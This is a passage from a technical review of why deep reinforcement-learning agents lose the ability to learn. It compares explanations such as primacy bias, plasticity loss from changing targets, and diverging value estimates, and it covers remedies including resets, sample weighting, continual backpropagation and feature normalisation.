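Keeping the buffer was essential, because DrQ had to learn almost from scratch after every reset that also emptied it. Restoring the original starting weights worked about as well as drawing new random ones, so the problem did not come from an unlucky initialisation.

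### Why a growing buffer favours old data

SAC usually keeps every transition it has collected and samples them uniformly. Uniform sampling treats all transitions alike at any one moment, but the older ones have been in the buffer for longer. When the buffer holds i transitions, each draw has a 1/i chance of picking any particular one. If the agent makes β draws per step (the replay ratio times the batch size), then by step N it has used transition number t about

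β × (1/t + 1/(t+1) + … + 1/N) ≈ β ln(N/t)

times. With one update per step and batches of 256, after a million steps the agent has used transition 1,000 about 1,770 times, transition 500,000 about 177 times, and transition 900,000 only 27 times.

In *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control*, Kang, Hu and colleagues (2025) prove bounds of this form and argue that resets leave the imbalance in place. This is only partly true when the whole network is reset. The new weights do not depend on earlier draws, and every transition already in the buffer is equally likely to be drawn from then on. Only data that arrive after the reset are at a disadvantage.

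That disadvantage may still matter. Kang and colleagues trained SAC at a replay ratio of 10 on humanoid-walk and measured the value network's error on data of different ages. Even with seven resets, the error on the newest data spiked late in training. They then gave old data less weight and added fresh layers to the value network as training went on. Together, these changes raised the final score over resets alone by 53% on humanoid-walk and 27% on the HalfCheetah running task.

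Over-sampling old data can't be the whole explanation, though. DrQ's buffer held only the latest 100,000 transitions, so in most runs the earliest experience had left it long before training ended. Resets still raised DrQ's score by a third. If early experience was to blame for DrQ's lower score without resets, its effects must have persisted in the weights.

### Weaker gradients from new data

*The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* connects the growing buffer to loss of plasticity. Besides the possible loss of rank in the neural tangent kernel, it proposes a second mechanism, in which the gradient weakens as a result of simple arithmetic.

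Suppose training proceeds in rounds, each of which adds one episode to the buffer and then fits the network fully. At the end of round k − 1, the network sits at a minimum of its loss, so the gradient is zero. Round k adds new data, which make up 1/k of the buffer. If the targets for the old data stay the same, those data still contribute no gradient, and the whole gradient at the start of the round is

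(1/k) × (gradient of the loss on the new data)

In round 10, the gradient from the new data is a tenth of its full size, and in round 1,000 it is a thousandth. The paper argues that gradients this weak can leave the network stuck near saddle points, where the loss is almost flat even though better solutions exist.

The condition that targets stay unchanged is strong. The full theorem has a second term for the change in targets, which need not shrink as k grows. This term drops out of the proof because the proof is restricted to the last step of an episode, where there is no next state to bootstrap from. For all earlier steps, the result shows only that the contribution of new data shrinks, not that the total gradient does. Even this shrinkage stops once a buffer of fixed size is full. The agents in the experiments also used Adam or a close variant, which rescales each step by the recent size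 of the gradients, so a small gradient does not by itself mean small steps.

The proposed remedy, Sample Weight Decay (SWD), draws recent transitions more often. A transition's weight falls in a straight line with its age until it reaches a minimum:

weight = max( w_min, 1 − age / T )

The chance of drawing a transition is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The SAC experiments used T = 80,000 steps and w_min = 0.1. With these settings, the newest 72,000 transitions in a buffer of a million supply about 30% of each batch, compared with 7% under uniform sampling. The minimum weight keeps old data in use but limits the correction. No transition can be more than ten times as likely to be drawn as under uniform sampling, so if the buffer keeps growing, the share of new data still falls in proportion to 1/k.

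On Humanoid Run, where a simulated human body has to run, SWD improved SAC at every replay ratio tested:

| Replay ratio | SAC | SAC with SWD | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 188 | 236 | 25% |
| 2 | 229 | 268 | 17% |
| 5 | 219 | 285 | 30% |

The agent used SimBa, a network design with built-in normalisation, so normalisation had not removed the problem that SWD corrects. SWD also improved Double DQN on three Atari games and TD3, a relative of SAC with a deterministic policy, on five simulated bodies. Reported gains in interquartile mean ranged from 13.7% to 30.1% across the experiments. Recomputing a million weights takes time, but *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* describes a faster version that groups transitions of similar age. This version scored 225 on Humanoid Run, against 229 for exact weighting, and took barely longer than uniform sampling.

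The best evidence that the direction of the weighting matters is a reversed version that favours old transitions. On Humanoid Run, it scored lower than uniform sampling, produced smaller gradients, and left more units with almost no gradient relative to the rest of their layer.

Squaring the linear decay cut the return from 229 to 133, well below plain SAC's 190. The paper attributes this drop to forgetting too fast. But a linear decay with T = 20,000 scored between 218 and 241, even though it forgets faster than a squared decay with T = 80,000.

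SWD may also work for a reason unrelated to plasticity. The same paper proves a bound on the agent's performance that depends on its errors along the paths taken by the current and best policies, not on its errors in old data. Sampling recent transitions concentrates updates on states the agent now visits, which could help even a network that has not lost plasticity. *Debiased Model-based Representations for Sample-efficient Continuous Control* (2026) also proposes a sampling method, which favours transitions that are both recent and badly predicted.

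### Error on transitions the agent has not trained on

Detecting overfitting requires testing a network on data it has not trained on. In *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Regulating Overfitting*, Li, Kumar and colleagues (2023) set some transitions aside and measured the network's TD error on them, which is the squared gap between its estimate and its bootstrapped target.

They first checked other reasons why SAC gets worse at high replay ratios, focusing on the fish-swim task. They took the complete log of a SAC agent that had learned well with the help of resets and fed it gradually to new agents with replay ratios of 1, 3, 9 and 20. Higher ratios still led to worse performance even though all the agents received the same good data, so poor data collection alone cannot explain the failure.

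Next they shuffled the log before feeding it in, so that the amount of data grew but the mixture stayed the same. Higher ratios still did worse, so a changing data distribution is not a sufficient explanation either. The first transitions in the shuffled log were a random sample of everything the agent had done, rather than its first attempts. The early data in the primacy bias may therefore do harm simply because there are so few of them.

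Held-out TD error rose with the replay ratio on fish-swim. To test how well this error tracks performance, Li and colleagues used several measures to choose among the four ratios and recorded the chosen agent's rank, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Random choice would give an average rank of 2.5.

| Measure used to choose | Average rank, fish-swim | Average rank, seven tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out TD error | 1.36 | 1.61 |
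| Training TD error | 2.44 | 1.70 |
| Error of the estimates against observed returns | 2.22 | 1.70 |
| Value gap between the policy's actions and stored ones | 2.28 | 1.82 |

Held-out error is by far the best guide on fish-swim, but across all seven tasks taken together it is only slightly better than training error, so much of the evidence for it comes from that one task.

Li and colleagues also used held-out TD error to choose between regularisers during training. Agents with different regularisers learned from one shared buffer, and the agent with the lowest held-out error chose the action nine times out of ten. The buffer had to be shared because TD error tends to grow as an agent finds more reward, so with separate buffers the least successful agent could look best. Over 13 tasks, this method had an average rank of 3.15 out of seven, compared with 3.60 for the best single regulariser.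 On one task, acrobot-swingup, it settled on an inferior regulariser.

The two groups got different results from ordinary regularisation. In Nikishin and colleagues' experiments, an L2 penalty lowered SAC's best score from 501 to 412, and dropout, which switches off random units during training, lowered it to 219. Li and colleagues found that weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each update, worked well on the Control Suite at a replay ratio of 9. They applied it only to the value network, and not to its last layer, whereas the L2 penalty also covered the policy network. So the failure of one penalty does not show that only resets can help.

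### What overfitting means when the targets are estimates

In supervised learning, a model overfits when its error is low on the training examples but much higher on new examples from the same source. The labels are equally trustworthy in both sets. In TD learning, the label includes the network's own estimate, so a low error shows that the estimates agree with one another, but they can still be wrong.

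In the maze with a reward only at the goal, a network that outputs 0 for every cell has no TD error before the agent finds the goal, on stored or held-out transitions, even though 0 is far too low near the goal. The error jumps when the agent first finds the reward, which is also when it can start to learn something. The error also depends on the scale of the values, so if all rewards and estimates become ten times larger, the squared error becomes a hundred times larger. High held-out error can therefore come from inflated values as well as from memorised transitions, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it does not by itself prove overfitting.

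Dividing the held-out error by the training error removes the effect of scale. Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024) used this ratio when comparing 64 SAC variants on 14 tasks in *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*. They highlight overestimated values and signs of lost plasticity, but not overfitting, as strongly linked to low returns. They also found that resets changed the measures of overfitting and overestimation, often more than methods designed for those problems. The success of resets therefore does not show that overfitting was the original problem.

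In *Fisher-Guided Selective Forgetting*, Falzari and Sabatelli (2025) look for the primacy bias in the trace of the Fisher information matrix (the average squared gradient of the log-likelihood, summed over all weights), which measures how sensitive the network is to changes in its weights. They interpret a steep rise in the trace followed by a fall as the sign that a network has memorised early data and then become less responsive. This pattern appeared in the Quadruped task, where resets raised SAC's score from 650 to 780, but not in Swimmer, where resets made almost no difference. These results suggest that the pattern identifies harm from early data, but two tasks are too few to establish this.

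Researchers now use "primacy bias" for more than strict overfitting. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) apply it to language models trained by reinforcement learning. They treat pre-training on text as the early experience, and argue that the model keeps relying on its old features when hard problems require new ones.

The agents' training data give a further reason to separate the two ideas. More data normally reduce overfitting, but heavily primed SAC did not recover after almost a million new transitions. Kang and colleagues also measured error across the whole buffer. After millions of updates on those transitions, SAC without resets had a much higher error than the versions with resets. The network without resets could no longer fit its training data, whereas a network that had only overfitted would have a low error on them.

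## The view that a long run of changing targets reduces the ability to learn

A long series of changing targets could also explain why a network stops fitting its own training data. According to Lyle and colleagues, fitting one target after another leaves a network with weights from which gradient descent learns slowly, whatever the new data are. The harm should therefore build up as training goes on, and early data have no special importance.

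### Testing whether a network can still learn

Two networks can give the same outputs but differ greatly in what they can learn next. Suppose both output zero for every state, one because its last-layer weights are zero, the other because every ReLU in its last hidden layer receives a negative input. Gradient descent can quickly change the first network's outputs by adjusting its last layer. In the second network, no gradient passes through the ReLUs, so training can at most shift the output by the same amount for every state.

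Lyle and colleagues built a measure on this idea, which they call target-fitting capacity. The experimenter draws a random target function f, trains the network on it for a fixed number of steps, starting from its current weights θ and ending at weights θ′, and records the remaining error:

C = average over f and x of ( g(x; θ′) − f(x) )²

Here g is the network's output and x is an input. Despite the name, C is an error, so a higher value means less capacity.

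Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, reversed the sign by subtracting the final loss from a baseline b:

plasticity(θ) = b − average over f of (loss after training on f from θ)

The baseline b can be the loss from always predicting the mean of the targets. If b is 0.5, and a fresh network reduces the loss to 0.05 while an agent's network reduces it only to 0.3, their plasticities are 0.45 and 0.2. The agent's network has lost 0.25 in plasticity, and this difference would be the same for any b.

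The result does depend on the targets in the test, known as the probe. An agent's own bootstrapped targets would be a poor choice, because in a game where the agent has found no reward, a network that can output only zero fits them perfectly. The 2023 paper uses

target(x) = a + sin( 100,000 × h(x) )

where h is another randomly initialised network. Multiplying by 100,000 makes the sine run through many cycles between similar states, so the targets are close to random noise and the network has to memorise them. The offset a is the mean of the tested network's current predictions. Without it, a network whose values had risen to around 50 would start far from its targets, and a fresh network would have an unfair advantage. Training lasts 2,000 steps, which is enough for a fresh network to succeed.

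Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that a single offset does not give every network the same starting error. If a network's predictions vary between states with a standard deviation of 10, its squared error at the start of the 2023 probe is about 100.5, of which only 0.5 comes from the sine. A fresh network with almost flat predictions starts near 0.5. Bordne and Biedenkapp therefore add the random sine to the network's own prediction for each state, so every network starts near 0.5, and they measure the fraction of this error that training removes. The 2023 probe tests unlearning and learning together, while theirs tests only whether the network can adjust what it already predicts. Agents need both abilities, but a decline on the 2023 probe may partly reflect predictions that have correctly come to differ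 more between states.

The difficulty of the targets also matters, because a damaged network can still fit targets that are too easy, and even a fresh network fails on ones that are too hard. Random targets also represent every signal a network might have to fit, whereas an agent in one game has to learn only the value functions of its own improving policies. A network could fit random targets poorly and still learn those value functions.

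### Thirty targets in a row

Lyle and colleagues first tested their claim without a reinforcement-learning agent. They trained a network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset to predict the outputs of a randomly initialised network for each image. After a fixed number of steps, they replaced the target network with a new random one and continued training from the current weights, repeating this 30 times. The images never changed and training involved no bootstrapping, so any decline in the network's ability to learn had to come from the sequence of targets.

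Small networks fitted the later targets less and less well, while the largest, with about a million weights for the 1,000 images, fitted later targets better than earlier ones. The protection from network size depended on the task, since some larger networks that could still fit smooth targets lost capacity on targets they had to memorise. Lyle and colleagues chose the settings that needed the least compute to show the effect, so the experiment shows that changing targets can reduce capacity but not how often they do.

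The researchers then tested real agents: DQN, Rainbow, and QR-DQN, which predicts a range of possible returns instead of one average. Each played five Atari games for 50 million frames. Every million frames, the researchers saved a copy of the network and trained it to match random targets on states from the agent's replay buffer at that point. On average, later copies fit the targets modestly worse in most games. The paper gives the length of this extra training as 50,000 steps in one place and 10,000 in another. Also, because each copy trained on states from its own buffer, later targets may have been harder for any network to fit if later buffers held more varied states.

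Their remedy, initial feature regularisation (InFeR), is meant to preserve what the network could do at the start. It adds several linear outputs to the features and trains them to keep producing scaled-up versions of their initial values. On the MNIST sequence, this almost eliminated the loss of capacity. On Atari, it improved Rainbow on average but slowed it in some games, such as Asteroids. Doubling the width of the last hidden layer reduced or removed most of these slowdowns, which suggests that preserving the old outputs had used up capacity the smaller network needed.

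### Fitting the data and generalising from it

All these tests measure trainability, but a network can remain trainable and still generalise worse. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) associates the loss of trainability with sequences of unrelated tasks, and the loss of generalisation with warm starts, in which training continues from old weights after new data arrive.

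Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained image classifiers on half of a dataset and then on all of it, and compared them with fresh networks that trained on all of it from the start. Both versions of a deep network reached the same training accuracy on the CIFAR-10 images, but the warm-started one classified unseen images less well:

| Dataset (18-layer network, Adam optimiser) | Fresh start | Warm start |
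|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 93.6% | 93.5% |

The labels did not change in this experiment, and both halves were random samples of the same images. A few passes through the first half were enough to do harm. This kind of damage therefore needs neither a long series of tasks nor changing targets, and it is closer to the primacy bias than to capacity loss. With other learning rates and batch sizes, some warm-started networks matched fresh ones, but they took just as long to train and their final weights bore little resemblance to their starting weights, so they had in effect started over.

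Ash and Adams found a remedy that needs less computation, called shrink and perturb, which multiplies every weight by a number λ between 0 and 1 and adds a little random noise before training on the new data. In a three-layer ReLU network without bias terms, halving every weight divides the outputs by eight but leaves the highest-scoring class the same, so the network keeps most of what it had learned. After training on the new data, it generalised about as well as a newly initialised network, and it fitted the data much sooner.

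Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to an agent's situation. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 for 2,500 passes, altering the data during the first 1,000 and using the full, correct dataset for the rest. In one version, the dataset started small and grew. In another, all the labels were wrong at first and were gradually corrected. The third also corrected the labels gradually, but drew new wrong labels at every pass.

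| First 1,000 passes | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 0.17% | 14.8% |
| Wrong labels, changing every pass | 0.19% | 16.8% |
| Fixed wrong labels, gradually corrected | 0.20% | 19.2% |
| Growing dataset | 0.18% | 23.4% |

The networks ended up fitting the training images almost equally well, but training on the growing dataset raised the test error by more than half. An agent's replay buffer also starts small and grows.

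To find out why, Igl and colleagues trained networks on partly corrupted data, measured how useful the resulting features were for the correct task, and then trained the same networks on correct data. Nearly useless features, which allowed an accuracy of about 30%, did much less harm to the final result than features that allowed about 60%. If the early training had only made units unresponsive, the networks with the worst features should have recovered no better than the rest. Igl and colleagues conclude that a network replaces useless features but keeps mediocre ones that are good enough to reuse. The networks that generalised worst also spread their features over more directions, whereas Kumar and colleagues associated poor performance with too few directions.

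The proposed remedy is distillation, in which a freshly initialised network (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of the old one (the teacher). On CIFAR-10, a student trained on the teacher's predictions for the training images, without the true labels, generalised as well as a network whose targets had never changed. The teacher's outputs on those images were sound, so the problem was in the features that produced them.

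For PPO, Igl and colleagues turned this into iterated relearning (ITER). While the agent trains, a new network learns to match its action probabilities and value estimates, then replaces the agent's current network, and the process repeats. Unlike a full reset, this preserves the agent's behaviour, so it works without a replay buffer. On six games from ProcGen, a benchmark that tests agents on levels they have not played, ITER raised the average test score even though the agents with and without it both used weight decay. In one game, Climber, the test score rose but the training score did not, as expected if the new network had learned better features. But distillation can also improve generalisation in networks trained on unchanging data, so the gain doesn't prove that non-stationarity caused the original network's poorer generalisation.

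In reinforcement learning, it is hard to separate a loss of the ability to fit new data from a loss of the ability to generalise. An agent keeps meeting states it has not trained on, and its estimates for those states affect both its targets and its actions. Poor generalisation can therefore slow learning even when the network can fit any batch it receives. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, leave open whether one mechanism causes both losses.

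### Cycling through Atari games

In *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained a Rainbow agent on a sequence of games for 20 million frames each, returning to the first game after the last. They did not reset the agent's weights or empty its replay buffer between games. The longest runs covered two billion frames and took 50 days.

Rainbow usually learned a game well on its first visit. On later visits, it learned more slowly and reached lower scores in most games, and in some it eventually made no progress. Forgetting explains why it had to relearn each game, but a network that had only forgotten should relearn as well as a new one. By the tenth visit to Alien, its weights changed only 20% as much as on the first, although its error was large. The weights of an agent that had played only Alien for the same number of frames still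 changed 75% as much.

In parts of the network, fewer than 1% of the units still gave non-zero outputs, so Abbas and colleagues tried the concatenated ReLU (CReLU) as a remedy. It replaces each unit's single output with two, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). An input of 3 gives (3, 0) and an input of −2 gives (0, 2), so one of the two is non-zero unless the input is exactly zero. With CReLUs, Rainbow performed at least as well on every later visit to a game as on its first. CReLU doubles the number of outputs and so enlarges the next layer, but a version with fewer weights also kept its plasticity. The agent still forgot each game between visits.

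Rainbow lost less plasticity when the tasks were similar. Some Atari games have several modes with slightly different rules, and Abbas and colleagues cycled the agent through the modes of three of these games. It clearly lost plasticity only in Breakout, where some modes let the player catch or steer the ball. In Freeway it relearned faster each time it returned to a mode, and in Space Invaders it kept performing well in all modes but one. The experiments took so long that each curve averages only five runs, and the researchers present the results as demonstrations that such failures can happen.

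### Thousands of tasks, and replacing the least useful units

Dohare and colleagues made the sequences much longer. For Continual ImageNet, they divided photographs into pairs of classes, such as cats and houses, and trained one network to distinguish each pair in turn. The tasks did not get harder, so a drop in accuracy meant the network was learning less well. Accuracy on new images reached 88% in early tasks, but by the 2,000th task the network did little better than a linear classifier, and with some learning rates it did worse.

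Their second sequence used CIFAR-100 and added five classes at a time until the network had to recognise all 100. The network kept training on the old classes, which limited forgetting. Up to 40 classes, it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same classes, so its earlier training was helping. Beyond 40 classes it fell behind, and at 100 its accuracy was 5% lower.

Dohare and colleagues trained networks with layers of 100 to 10,000 units on a sequence of MNIST tasks, each of which scrambled the pixels in a new way. Performance fell most in the smallest networks, but even the largest declined somewhat over 150 tasks, so large size gave less protection than in the 30-target experiment.

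Their remedy, continual backpropagation, combines ordinary gradient descent with a steady replacement of little-used units. It gives every hidden unit a utility score, which it updates at each step:

utility ← 0.99 × utility + 0.01 × |output| × (sum of the absolute outgoing weights)

A unit with a typical output of 0.5 and outgoing weights whose absolute values sum to 2 settles at a utility of 1. If its output drops to 0.01, its utility falls towards 0.02, because it now contributes very little to the next layer.

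The algorithm replaces the units with the lowest utility. It draws a new unit's incoming weights from the initial distribution and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the unit has no effect on the output at first. Because this also makes its utility zero, the algorithm protects it from replacement for a set number of updates. Replacement is slow, at a rate of 0.00001 per unit per step in the CIFAR-100 experiment, or about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512.

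On CIFAR-100, continual backpropagation removed the loss of plasticity completely. On the 5,000th ImageNet task, a network trained this way reached its best accuracy after about 10 passes through the data, whereas a fresh network needed about 125. The trained network had kept something useful from earlier tasks that a full reset would have discarded. L2 penalties and shrink-and-perturb also helped on ImageNet.

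Dohare and colleagues trained PPO to make a simulated four-legged "ant" walk, and changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. PPO did well until the first change and then got steadily worse. Part of the decline came from the standard settings of the Adam optimiser, which can turn a sudden large gradient into a very large change in the weights. PPO did much better with improved settings, but its performance still declined after the first few changes in friction. Adding an L2 penalty and continual backpropagation largely prevented this.

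### From task sequences to a single game

Most of these sequences differ from ordinary reinforcement learning in ways that worsen the damage. Each new random target or pixel scrambling is unrelated to the last, whereas an agent's successive value functions usually have much in common. Dohare and colleagues note that plasticity loss may not occur at all over a small number of tasks, and that a large replay buffer can hide the effect of new data. Slow change can still do harm. In one of their experiments, a single input bit changed at long intervals, and the error eventually rose with all six kinds of unit they tested. But that network had only five hidden units and was too small to represent its target, so the result is weak evidence about networks with hundreds.

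Dohare and colleagues tested this view more directly by repeating the ant experiment with constant friction. PPO improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. By 20 million steps, the ant failed in every episode and could not relearn to walk. Standard PPO also declined on two other simulated bodies, Hopper and Walker. PPO can therefore fail in the same way even when the task never changes.

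This result may not explain failures in runs of normal length. Studies of these tasks typically stop at 3 million steps, about where the ant's decline began, while Dohare and colleagues ran theirs for 50 million or more. Bad data may also have contributed to the collapse, because the agent gathered its own data and an ant that keeps falling over learns little about walking. A fresh agent also falls over at first but learns within a few million steps, so bad data can't be the whole explanation unless the collapsed agent also explored less. Grieco and colleagues found that the randomness of PPO's actions significantly affects how much plasticity it loses, which makes it harder to attribute the collapse to changing targets alone.

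In Atari, CReLUs prevented the damage that a cycle of games did to Rainbow, but they performed only about as well as ordinary ReLUs over 100 million frames on one game. If training on a single game did the same damage, CReLUs should have scored higher there too, so this is evidence against a large effect. Abbas and colleagues expected no notable loss of plasticity in this setting, although they did not test the single-game networks with a probe. Klein and colleagues, however, list Phoenix and Space Invaders among the single games in which agents do lose plasticity. In Abbas and colleagues' experiments, Space Invaders was one of the games where changing modes did little harm, so the result must depend on more than the game.

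*The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* treats each round of optimisation as a new task because the loss function changes every round, so training on a single game counts as a long sequence of tasks. This does not show that these rounds damage the ability to learn as much as unrelated tasks do. *Plasticine* (2025), a set of tools for testing remedies, treats standard training on one game as the mildest of its settings and predicts that plasticity loss will grow as the environment changes more.

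### Plasticity during ordinary training runs

Bordne and Biedenkapp used their revised probe to track plasticity while SAC learned three Control Suite tasks in normal-length runs of one million steps. They added different amounts of random noise to the observations or actions, and compared plain SAC with versions that used resets, normalisation or both.

The link between plasticity and success varied from task to task. On quadruped-run, most runs that did no better than random play had lost nearly all their plasticity, and runs that kept more tended to score higher. On humanoid-walk, many agents failed after only a mild loss of plasticity. On the easiest task, walker-run, agents with less plasticity did slightly better on average, and noise in the observations made networks more plastic. Resets improved final scores on the two harder tasks but not on walker-run.

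These results suggest that lost plasticity can limit ordinary training on hard tasks, but they do not establish whether noise or the loss of plasticity comes first. Bordne and Biedenkapp argue that each makes the other worse, because noise speeds up the loss of plasticity and a less plastic network then learns less from its noisy data. The averages are over five runs per setting.

The timing of the plasticity loss fits poorly with the idea that damage builds up over a long run of targets. On the two harder tasks, with the strongest observation noise and a replay ratio of 4, plasticity fell most in the earliest part of training, before the network had fitted many targets. It fell again after each reset, but by less each time. A reset network is trained on a new series of bootstrapped targets, but it starts with more data in its replay buffer than the previous network had. The smaller drops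 are therefore easier to explain by the amount of data available at the start than by the number of targets.

The worst case was plain SAC on quadruped-run with strong observation noise, where the value estimates also grew enormously and training never recovered. Bordne and Biedenkapp conclude that, for SAC in noisy tasks, keeping TD learning stable matters more than preventing the network from overfitting its early samples.

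## The view that diverging value estimates are the main fault

In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) argue that exploding value estimates are a major reason why agents stop learning at high replay ratios. They argue that researchers have partly mistaken this divergence for overfitting to early data.

On the Control Suite, the reward is at most 1 per step, so with a discount of 0.99 the return cannot exceed 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. SAC also counts a bonus for acting randomly, which shifts this limit somewhat, but an estimate many times larger than 100 must be too high.

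### The priming experiment again

Hussing and colleagues repeated Nikishin and colleagues' heavy-priming experiment on Finger-spin, a simple task in which a simulated finger spins an object. SAC collected 1,000 transitions, made 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates on them, and then returned to ordinary training. They ran each setting five times.

During priming, the average value estimate started at a reasonable level and then exploded, even for the state-action pairs in the buffer that the network was training on. With more priming, the estimates grew larger and the agent started to learn later. Many runs still recovered once new data had brought the estimates down, although this took a long time and many samples.

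In other runs the estimates dropped abruptly from very high to very low, and the effective rank of the features fell with them. If the rank did not fall too far, new data restored it and the agent went on learning. After exceptionally strong divergence, the agent struggled to learn. Hussing and colleagues suspect that in the worst cases the policy had also collapsed, so that the agent saw hardly any new data.

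The stored data stayed fixed during priming, so a changing data distribution cannot have caused the explosion. The targets still changed, because they depended on the network's own estimates and on the policy.

### From unseen actions to inflated values

The proposed explanation starts with SAC's targets, which use the action the current policy would take in the next state. The buffer often holds no example of that action, so if the network overestimates its value, no stored reward corrects the mistake directly. Training also pushes the policy towards actions with high estimates, which makes overestimated actions more likely to enter the targets.

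The error can spread to pairs that are in the buffer. Suppose a stored pair has a single feature equal to 1, the unseen next pair has a feature of 1.1, the reward is 0 and the discount factor is 0.99. If the last-layer weight is w, the estimated values are w and 1.1w, so the target for the stored pair is 0.99 × 1.1w = 1.089w. Fitting this target raises w by 8.9%, which raises the next target by the same proportion. After 100 rounds, the estimate for the stored pair is about 5,000 times its original size, although the true value is 0.

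In a deep network, a large error in the estimates also produces large gradients, and Hussing and colleagues conjecture that the Adam optimiser speeds up the resulting growth. Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. With the usual settings, the first average covers roughly the last 10 updates and the second roughly the last 1,000. If tiny gradients jump to a larger, steady size, the average gradient catches up long before the average squared gradient does. Ten updates after the jump, the steps are about 6.5 times as large as they will be once both averages have settled.

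Two experiments tested parts of this chain. In one, the researchers kept the policy's actions close to those in the buffer during priming by adding a term to its loss. The values still diverged, but much less. This suggests that unseen actions contribute to the divergence but are not its only cause. The constraint would be a poor remedy in ordinary training because it stops the agent from exploring.

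The other experiment changed the optimiser during priming. With plain gradient descent plus momentum, which averages the gradients but not their squares, the divergence almost disappeared. With RMSProp, which averages only the squares, it was even larger than with Adam, so averaging the squares seems to be the harmful part. However, plain gradient descent can also make the estimates converge very slowly, so it may have done better partly because it had less time to inflate them. The comparison used ELUs, which are smoother than ReLUs, because with ReLUs the policy network itself diverged under plain gradient descent.

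Nikishin and colleagues found that resetting only the optimiser's averages made almost no difference to DrQ. Adam could still play a role, because the averages rebuild within about 1,000 updates and clearing them leaves the inflated weights in place.

To limit overestimation, SAC trains two value networks and uses the lower of their estimates in each target. The values still diverged, so Hussing and colleagues treat the problem as an optimisation failure that goes beyond the statistical bias the second network is meant to correct.

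### Moving the scale of the values to the last layer

Weight decay and dropout both reduced the divergence during priming, but not enough. With ReLUs, dropout let the agent recover much of its final return, while weight decay never led to very high performance. With ELUs, dropout did significantly worse, and weight decay produced estimates that were too low for the returns the agent obtained. Both methods act on the whole network, so they can hold estimates down even where the data support high ones. Their strength also needs tuning for each task, which takes a lot of compute at high replay ratios.

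Hussing and colleagues instead changed the value network so that its feature vector always has length 1:

Q(s, a) = w · φ(s, a) / ‖φ(s, a)‖

Here φ is the feature vector before normalisation, ‖φ‖ is its length, and w holds the last layer's weights. The method, unit-ball normalisation, takes one line of code.

In an ordinary ReLU network with two hidden layers and no bias terms, doubling all the hidden weights multiplies every value by four. With normalisation, the same change leaves every value unchanged, because only the direction of φ matters. No estimate can then exceed the length of w, whether or not the action appears in the buffer, and the network can raise its values past that limit only by making w longer.

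Normalisation would also stop the growth in the small example. Both features would become 1, the target would be 0.99w, and the estimate would shrink towards its true value of 0. More generally, vectors of length 1 can never meet the condition for failure on frozen features that Kumar and colleagues gave in *DR3*. The condition requires an average dot product of at least 1/γ, which is more than 1, and the dot product of two such vectors is at most 1. Normalisation therefore removes one cause of divergence, but it does not guarantee convergence, because TD learning can fail in other ways and w can still grow.

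The gradient through the normalisation step can become large when φ is very short. Hussing and colleagues acknowledge this, but it caused no trouble in their experiments. After 100,000 priming updates, the normalised agent started to learn at once, and its average estimate was about a tenth of its undiscounted return. This is the right ratio because a steady reward of 1 gives a discounted return of 100 and an undiscounted return of 1,000 over an episode. The hidden layers had smaller weights than those in the ordinary network, and most of the scaling took place in the last layer.

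### Results in ordinary training

The same divergence appears without priming. On humanoid-run, at a replay ratio of 32, SAC's value estimates for stored state-action pairs exploded at arbitrary points in training, not only near the start. Hussing and colleagues infer that the risk of divergence depends on how well the data cover the possible states and actions, rather than on how much data the agent has.

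They then compared unit-ball normalisation with periodic resets on 15 Control Suite tasks, with ten runs per task. Normalisation clearly improved on plain SAC at replay ratios of 8 and 32. SAC with normalisation at a replay ratio of 8 had a mean and interquartile mean comparable to those of SAC with resets at a replay ratio of 32, while using a quarter of the updates and discarding no weights.

The largest difference came on the dog tasks, which are among the hardest in the suite. SAC with resets did no better than a random policy, while SAC with normalisation performed very well at only one update per step. SAC with normalisation, resets and eight updates per step was competitive with TD-MPC2, a strong agent that learns a model of its environment and plans with it, though the TD-MPC2 results come from only three runs. Resets alone may fail because the values diverge before the agent finds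 any useful behaviour, so each new network starts with a buffer of poor data.

Divergence also depends on the task. Hussing and colleagues saw it in some tasks even at one update per step, while in others many updates per step did almost no harm. Divergence was much more likely in tasks whose early rewards were small and uninformative.

Normalisation left other problems unsolved. Scores fell slightly when the replay ratio rose from 8 to 32, and resetting only the policy network recovered a meaningful part of that loss. Resetting the value networks as well gave the best mean and interquartile mean. On hopper-hop, ordinary resets beat normalisation. The researchers suspected that using the lower of two value estimates made the agent too pessimistic to explore. The normalised agent did outperform resets on that task when it used a single value network, but this change made learning unstable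 in some other tasks.

### Would overfitting give accurate values on seen data?

Hussing and colleagues argue that if the network had merely overfitted its early data, its value estimates for that data would be correct. In their experiments these estimates were wildly wrong, so they conclude that the network had failed to fit the data properly.

The argument would hold in supervised learning, where the labels are fixed, but it is weaker for bootstrapped targets. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) shows this with an example. Suppose every reward is 0, so every true value is 0, and the data contain one transition, from a first state to a second. If the discount factor is 0.99 and the network gives the first state a value of 50 and the second a value of 50/0.99, or about 50.5, the target for the first is 50. The TD error is then zero, even though the first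 state's value is wrong by 50. The error would also be zero for any other first value, as long as the second was that value divided by 0.99.

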